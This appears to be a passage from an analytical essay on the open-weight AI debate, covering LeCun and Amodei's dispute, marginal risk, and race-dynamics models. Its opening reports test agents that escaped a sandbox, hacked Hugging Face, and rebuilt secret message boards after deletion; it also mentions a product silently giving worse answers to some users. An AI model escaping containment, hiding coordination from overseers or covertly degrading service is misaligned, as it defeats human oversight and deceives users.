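Both sides could cite an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped what should have been an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the agents coordinated through secret message boards and set the boards up again after OpenAI deleted them. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that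 the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed. He may be right about the cause. But in 2023 he had given sandboxing as one of his reasons for not worrying, and one of the richest laboratories in the world had failed to build a sandbox that contained its agents.

Zuckerberg points out that Hugging Face used widely available open models to patch the holes, a real case of good AI cleaning up after bad AI. The programmer who blogs as antirez believes AI may soon be very dangerous, but he ranks open weights as the mildest of its risks because he expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier laboratory while it tests something new. The July incident fits his view well, and it is also a reason not to assume that closed laboratories will be reliable defenders.

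### Staying ahead of the attacker

Releasing a model's weights gives them to defenders and attackers on the same day. Openness may speed up progress, as LeCun hopes, but both sides benefit, so defenders need some other advantage. Zuckerberg's answer is computing power, which lets a government run more copies of the same model for longer. That may be enough against a lone criminal, but it is less reassuring if the government is the one misusing AI. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told TIME that authoritarian states would use models like Llama to entrench themselves, and that countries with weak institutions and little money would suffer most from AI-powered attacks.

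By 2026 Zuckerberg had added that defenders would in some cases have more advanced models too. He wants laboratories to give the US government checkpoints (unfinished versions of a model saved during training) so that it can find and fix weaknesses before the public gets the finished model. The proposal is sensible, but it also gives the state and a few companies a lead over everyone else, which is the imbalance that open models are supposed to prevent. Defenders get no head start if everyone receives the same AI at the same time, so a lead of a few months might be a fair compromise.

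Bengio also wants defensive AI. At a US Senate hearing in July 2023, he called for international work on countermeasures against dangerous systems, with some of the research classified and open only to trusted parties (the hearing is published almost in full in Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He and LeCun therefore agree that good AI should be ready to defend against bad AI, but they disagree about who should have the good AI.

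Being "more numerous and well-funded" is also no protection if one system can outgrow all the others. Zuckerberg himself describes how an AI that improves itself could become so efficient that it would have more intelligence than everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's computers. He hopes that several laboratories will reach that stage at about the same time and keep most of their computing power working for people, but neither is guaranteed.

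The TIME interviewer raised a different objection to the comparison with the police, which was that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, and nobody would have one in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that anyone in the United States can buy a gun, and that many people have access to "insanely powerful weapons" although the police keep their legal monopoly. Asked whether that was going well, he said that guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI.

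That answer may have been true in 2024, but it does not help his case much. American police are far stronger than any gunman and still usually arrive after the shooting. They keep order because most people fear arrest and because one person with a gun can kill only a limited number of people. A comparable AI police force would be good enough only if no single attack could be catastrophic.

### When defence is slower than attack

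LeCun's examples of successful defence are mostly about nuisances that come in large numbers. At the VivaTech conference, he said that email had brought spam and scams and that "we fixed those too", French Tech Journal reported. A spam filter that misses one message can still catch the next, and the same is true of software that looks for terrorist propaganda.

Cybersecurity could also come to favor defenders. Zuckerberg counts on outside scrutiny of open software, and on AI eventually making most code verifiably secure. At the 2023 hearing, the computer scientist Stuart Russell had wanted to go further and have computers refuse to run any program they could not prove safe. Either change would give defenders a lasting advantage. Until then, defenders have to get every repair to every machine that needs it, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine.

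Biology is a harder case for LeCun's side. Andrea Miotti, who directs the advocacy group Control AI, told TIME that a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years to deploy. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Dario Amodei likewise argued that a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with ordinary materials, but that defence would take years even if it went as well as the American programme for Covid vaccines. Defenders with an equally capable model would design a vaccine sooner, but they would still need time to test, manufacture and administer it.

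Zuckerberg treats biology as a special case. He asks for "additional humility", wants tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of new medicines, and says that the strategy should change if harmful examples begin to emerge. Tighter control and faster approval would help whether or not models are open, but waiting for examples is a poor plan when the first one could be a pandemic. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, complains that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of". The critics are right on this point, and LeCun's engineering analogy has the same gap, because engineers made turbojets safe partly by learning from crashes.

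### Weights that nobody can recall

Amodei told senators at a 2023 hearing that a dangerous AI model would sooner or later pass testing, and that somebody would then have to recall or modify it. A company that runs its own model can do that, because it can monitor how people use the model, cut off a user or change what the model will do. Once the company has released the weights, he said, the model is "entirely out of your hands" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*).

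Users value open models for the same reason. Nobody can take away a hospital's copy or watch what the hospital does with it. The powers on Amodei's list are the ones LeCun does not want a few companies to have. Konwinski gives an example of what can go wrong in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic adopted a policy that let its product silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train a competing AI, then reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski takes cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but he thinks Anthropic should never have assumed that the decision was its to make.

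Closed weights can also be stolen. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that most technology companies could not stop China from stealing their models, so closing them would mainly deprive universities and start-ups. Miotti replied that Zuckerberg's solution was to give the models away for free. Theft does limit what secrecy can achieve against a powerful state, but it is a weaker argument about everyone else, because few criminals could steal a frontier model, while nearly all of them could download an open one.

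### How much a released model adds

An irreversible release is a problem only if the model makes some harm easier. Supporters of open models want people to judge releases by marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. If a search engine supplies the same instructions, withholding the model protects no one. LeCun made this argument in the TIME interview, citing a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. By his account, the report found that current systems did not make it any easier to come up with a recipe for a bioweapon. Those systems could only repeat their public training data, he said, "which means you can get it from Google".

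The release of GPT-2 gives this view some support. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, held back the full version of the language model for fear of mass-produced fake news. According to *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), on the Chinese news site 观察者网, Cornell researchers later rated the credibility of the model's writing on a ten-point scale. A version with half as many parameters, which OpenAI had already released, scored 6.72 and the full model scored 6.91, so releasing the full model added almost no risk.

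Amodei's testimony about biology was more specific than the warnings about GPT-2. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge "that can't be found on Google or in textbooks", that the AI of 2023 could fill in a few of them unreliably, and that AI might fill in all of them within two to three years. In August 2026 Zuckerberg still described harmful examples as something that might emerge later. This is a reason for some caution about Amodei's dates, but it does not refute him, because he forecast what AI could do, not whether anyone would use it.

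LeCun's premise has held up less well. In the 2026 UN speech that Belshaw transcribed, he still described language models as good at storing knowledge and regurgitating it, but conceded that in coding and mathematics they can "invent new things a little bit", because a computer can check automatically whether a program or a proof is right. "A little bit" soon looked like an understatement. In August 2026, Platformer reported, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had made substantial progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, after an employee with no formal mathematical training set it to work. Invention isn't confined to those two fields either. The same column mentions scientists who have used AI to engineer new viruses that are harmless to humans.

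The exception for coding matters more than LeCun acknowledges. Hacking is largely writing code, and an attacker can check immediately whether an attack has worked. So by his own explanation, models can go beyond what anyone has published about hacking.

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot tried to deal with this before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The Next Web, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement, presumably because a model that is good at programming in general can work out much of the missing material. The attempt was still worthwhile, because anyone who has the weights can train a model to stop refusing requests but would have to teach it knowledge that it never learned.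 But an open model that scores 81 percent still adds a good deal to what a search engine offers.

Marginal risk also depends on what is already available. Once one laboratory has released a model that can hack at this level, a second release of similar strength adds very little risk. Every release could pass a test of marginal risk while the overall danger kept rising. It makes more sense to apply the test to the first model that reaches a new level of ability, before its weights are public.

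### The printing press and the quarrel of 2026

LeCun now compares restrictions on AI to attempts to suppress the printing press. In the UN speech he called limits on access "akin to medieval obscurantism". At VivaTech he said that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had both resisted printing, which went on to bring mass literacy and the Enlightenment, and he accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". When the US government stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models in June, he also condemned that ban in the same terms, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

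The analogy depends on his belief that language models spread knowledge but do not create it. It works for a chatbot that explains chemistry to a student in Senegal, but much less well for an agent. A book about burglary leads to a break-in only if a reader is willing and able to commit one, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in themselves.

The dispute intensified in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. US officials considered restrictions, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter opposing them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

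Amodei replied in the statement on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He added that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would be pointless, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses. He wants export controls on chips, action against the large-scale copying of models through their outputs, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disputed the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

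LeCun was not persuaded, and in October he called Amodei "deluded" in the interview with Forlini. On 22 November, responding on X to a clip of the 2023 testimony, he wrote that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2 so that open models would become illegal and "he would stay in control". Faisal observes that every business that adopts an open model is one less customer for Anthropic. This commercial interest is a good reason to check Amodei's claims about the danger, but it does not make them false.

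The charge that Anthropic wants to outlaw open models, taken literally, conflicts with what the company has published, but it has some merit. A closed model that proves dangerous in a test can still be sold with filters and monitoring, because its owner controls every copy. An open model with the same abilities may have no such remedy, so applying the same rule to both could keep the most capable open models from being released. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio into training models in separable modules, which might make open weights safer. If that research doesn't succeed, the release of such models will depend largely on how dangerous a model has to be to fail the test.

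LeCun himself told the Senate in 2023 that not every model should be open, and Amodei has since proposed a way to decide which ones should be. LeCun's replies in 2026 have mostly addressed Amodei's motives and argued that the danger is exaggerated. They give a developer little help in deciding which model to hold back.

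## Whether open competition makes a race more dangerous

A developer that holds back a dangerous model risks being overtaken by a less careful rival. The resulting pressure on developers to cut safety work is called race dynamics. Critics of open release think that openness makes this pressure worse, because sharing what developers have built helps others catch up. As the leader's lead shrinks, it has less time for safety work, until no single developer can slow down without losing its place.

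### What a lead is for

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this argument in detail in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). By openness he mostly meant promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. Releasing weights is different, because a rival can use and adapt the finished model but does not learn how to train the next one. Bostrom reasoned that if everybody has the same algorithms, developers will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front.

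He asks the reader to imagine that a team has a working advanced AI but needs six more months to design, build and test a way of controlling it. Some of that work may be impossible until the rest of the system exists. A team with a year's lead can take the six months, but a team with a two-month lead has to skip the work or let someone else, perhaps less careful, finish first. The same problem arises if safety makes the system slower or weaker, because a team with a small lead cannot accept the loss of performance.

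The number of competitors matters too. Bostrom expected a large enough field to contain at least one team that would go ahead without safeguards. If each team independently has a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is about 23 percent with five teams and about 92 percent with fifty.

Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. It spreads useful technology sooner and makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the gains from advanced AI. It also lets outsiders work on safety. Safety research may need outsiders more than other research does, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. And developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety.

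Bostrom tentatively judged that the tighter race weighed more for anyone whose main concern is humanity's long-term survival. He favoured openness about safety methods and developers' goals. Openness about code seemed less risky in the early years, since anything published then would have spread widely before the final stage anyway. A developer could start open and close later, but he noted that a policy the developer can reverse does not commit it to sharing the results. Meta has since shown that a company can easily reverse such a policy.

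### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which a team's lead and its wish to win both affect safety. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so raising s reduces a team's progress by the same amount. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

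Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is how much it minds the rival winning. This ranges from 0, when the team does not care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. When the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by dropping its own safety below s − D, so winning is worth at most s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays only if

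s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can be as safe as D/e without provoking a challenge. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader chooses s = min(1, D/e), which is the same formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. The probability of disaster is then 1 − s.

| | Lead D | Enmity e | Safety s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
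| Openness cuts only the lead | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Openness cuts both by two-thirds | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Openness cuts enmity much further | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

Openness makes the race safer in this model only if it lowers enmity (e) by a larger proportion than it lowers the lead (D). Much of the dispute is about which would fall more. Critics focus on the lead, but Armstrong and colleagues list "sharing technologies or discoveries" as a way to reduce enmity.

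More competitors also shrink the lead, even if nobody shares anything. When the model draws capabilities at random between 0 and some maximum μ, the average gap between the top two of n teams is μ/(n + 1). If μ is 0.9, that gap is 0.3 with two teams and 0.1 with eight. When e is 1, adding six secretive competitors raises the average risk from 0.7 to 0.9, as in the table.

Knowing rivals' capabilities can also add to the danger. With two teams, the same μ, and e set to 1, the chance of disaster is 0.55 if nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, and 0.7 if everyone knows them all. Open weights let rivals measure a model precisely. But companies also publish test scores for their closed models, so closing the weights would keep little of this information secret.

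The zero in the last row of the table is not reassuring, because haste is the only cause of disaster in the model. A real laboratory in no hurry might still fail to control its AI. The model also leaves out misuse, regulation and safety research by outsiders. It assumes that safety always slows a team down, although an assistant that reliably follows instructions is also a better product. Armstrong and colleagues mention further simplifications, such as giving every team the same level of enmity and ignoring how a race unfolds over time. The model can show whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, but its percentages are not forecasts.

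### Who would have to share

A loser minds losing less if it expects the winner to share, so openness would lower e mainly if it came from the winner. At present the leaders keep their best models closed, and the open models come from followers. Being able to download a Moonshot model does little to reassure a laboratory that is afraid of losing to OpenAI. Governments may be even harder to reassure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He is worried about who would be in charge, and releasing the weights for free would not resolve that concern.

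The critics' argument has a similar weakness. D is the distance between the leader and the runner-up. If both keep their models closed, a release by a developer further back changes D only if the runner-up learns more from it than the leader does. Open release would shrink the lead much more if the leader published its methods or its best weights. Bostrom was worried about this, but hardly any leading laboratory now does it.

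### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail proprietary ones. The count runs from the public release of the first proprietary model that scored at least as well on a common index to the public release of the open model's weights. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

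Other estimates of the gap between open and closed models are somewhat higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, which implies that they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

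An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on nine public tests but eight to ten months on eight private ones. The private figure may be fairer, since developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. This suggests that the open models are more than 93 days behind the true frontier.

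The gap matters most if all the leading closed laboratories pause together. The best open developers might then reach their level within three months to a year, after which the pause would depend on people who had never agreed to it. But much of this problem would remain even if Moonshot sold its model only as a service, because Moonshot would be just as close behind. Publishing the weights also gives everyone else with enough computing power a strong model to build on.

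### DeepSeek R1 as a test

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and published its weights and a paper on the training method. On 27 January Sam Altman wrote on X that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Days later he said on Reddit that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in earlier years and had been on the wrong side of history about open source. Amodei published an essay that called for tighter export controls on chips, a way of widening the American lead again.

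Altman's promise to bring releases forward is fairly direct evidence that an open release by a follower can make the leader release sooner, but weaker evidence about safety, because he did not say that OpenAI would test its models less. OpenAI had also planned its next reasoning model, o3-mini, before R1 came out, so the timing of that launch proves little. Altman also welcomed DeepSeek as a competitor, which it would have been even with closed weights. His remark about open source was a response to openness in particular, and OpenAI released its own open-weight models that August.

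Open models may also push leading laboratories to move faster by lowering prices. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that a laboratory recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins fall. Every week of delay uses up part of that period. Ball was writing about delays imposed by the US government, but a delay for safety has the same effect. Open models can shorten the period or reduce the profits made in it, since any company with suitable hardware can sell access to them. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", while the best closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks. Proprietary laboratories therefore have to keep improving their models to have something to charge for.

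That is a real drawback of openness, and it is awkward for LeCun because it comes from the low prices he counts as an advantage. But a cheap closed model would have some of the same effect, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the pressure comes from open models.

### Closed laboratories race too

Advocates of openness reply that proprietary laboratories would race anyway. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames the danger on a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, and observes that Anthropic was winning. Amodei believes that a careful company at the front can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's racing leads others to race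 towards superintelligence too, and that the safety standards it offers in return are still far too low. The racing they describe can happen without anyone publishing weights.

Zuckerberg's argument that closed models leak is stronger for races than for misuse, because the most important rivals in a race include states that might steal the models. If they did, secrecy would not preserve the lead that critics want to use for safety. However, an open release helps every rival rather than just the thief, and laboratories can improve their security.

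LeCun replies that fast, open progress keeps defenders ahead. That may help against somebody who misuses an older model, but it does not give a leading laboratory more time to make its next one safe. Bostrom thought that safety research was likely to be fairly open anyway, so opening up everything else might speed up capabilities more than safety. He also noted that openness lets outsiders help with safety, which could have the opposite effect, and he did not settle which effect is larger.

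Anthropic tried slowing down alone. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining (the first long stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that he wanted time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

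*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay and is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. So a leader can slow down somewhat on its own. It also isn't clear that investors mind. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), though rumours that weekend of a breakthrough against encryption may have helped.

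Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had merely reached a natural break between training runs.

Another of Anthropic's measures gives a better idea of how much competition reduces caution. Amodei wants a law under which companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, which it calls an experiment and may lengthen. For now, it is asking for a wait four to six times as long as the one it is willing to accept alone. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports Amodei suggesting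 that the company will not hold back alone while competitors pass it.

An earlier change in Anthropic's safety policy fits the same pattern. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, reports that the company now promises to withhold risky models only while it believes it is well ahead of its rivals. If that account is right, Anthropic's policy resembles the leader's strategy in the Armstrong model, in which safety depends on the size of the lead.

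In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian ones. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, Karpf notes, as one would expect of competitors who would each rather slow down together than alone. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement between the two countries is probably necessary. Open weights would make such an agreement harder to enforce, because nobody could withdraw the models already in circulation, but laboratories would need an agreement even if they kept all their weights secret.

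### When competitors hand over decisions

At the Munk Debate, Tegmark raised a danger that would remain even if nobody raced to build the first superintelligence. Companies, armies and states may each hand more decisions to AI than they would like because their rivals are doing so. A company whose managers make every decision may lose business to one that lets faster and cheaper AI decide, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not.

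*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including the David Krueger who argued that companies will undersupply safety, develops a broader version of this argument. It argues that economies and states have served people partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose bargaining power and institutions have less reason to look after them, even if no AI rebels or deceives anyone. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies could ignore its citizens, as some governments funded by oil do.

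This is a serious problem for the idea that AI is safe when it is aligned to its users. Even if every assistant did exactly what its owner wanted, competition among the owners could produce a society that few of them would have chosen. Loyal assistants might even speed up the process, because people would trust them with more decisions.

Open models could make a race more dangerous or less. Cheap open models make it easier to replace people, which adds to the pressure on others to do the same. They also let people own the AI they depend on. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. That kind of ownership preserves some of a community's control over its culture, but a firm that owns its model still has to compete with firms that have handed more of their decisions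 to AI. Banning open weights would not relieve that pressure, because those firms could rent a proprietary model instead.
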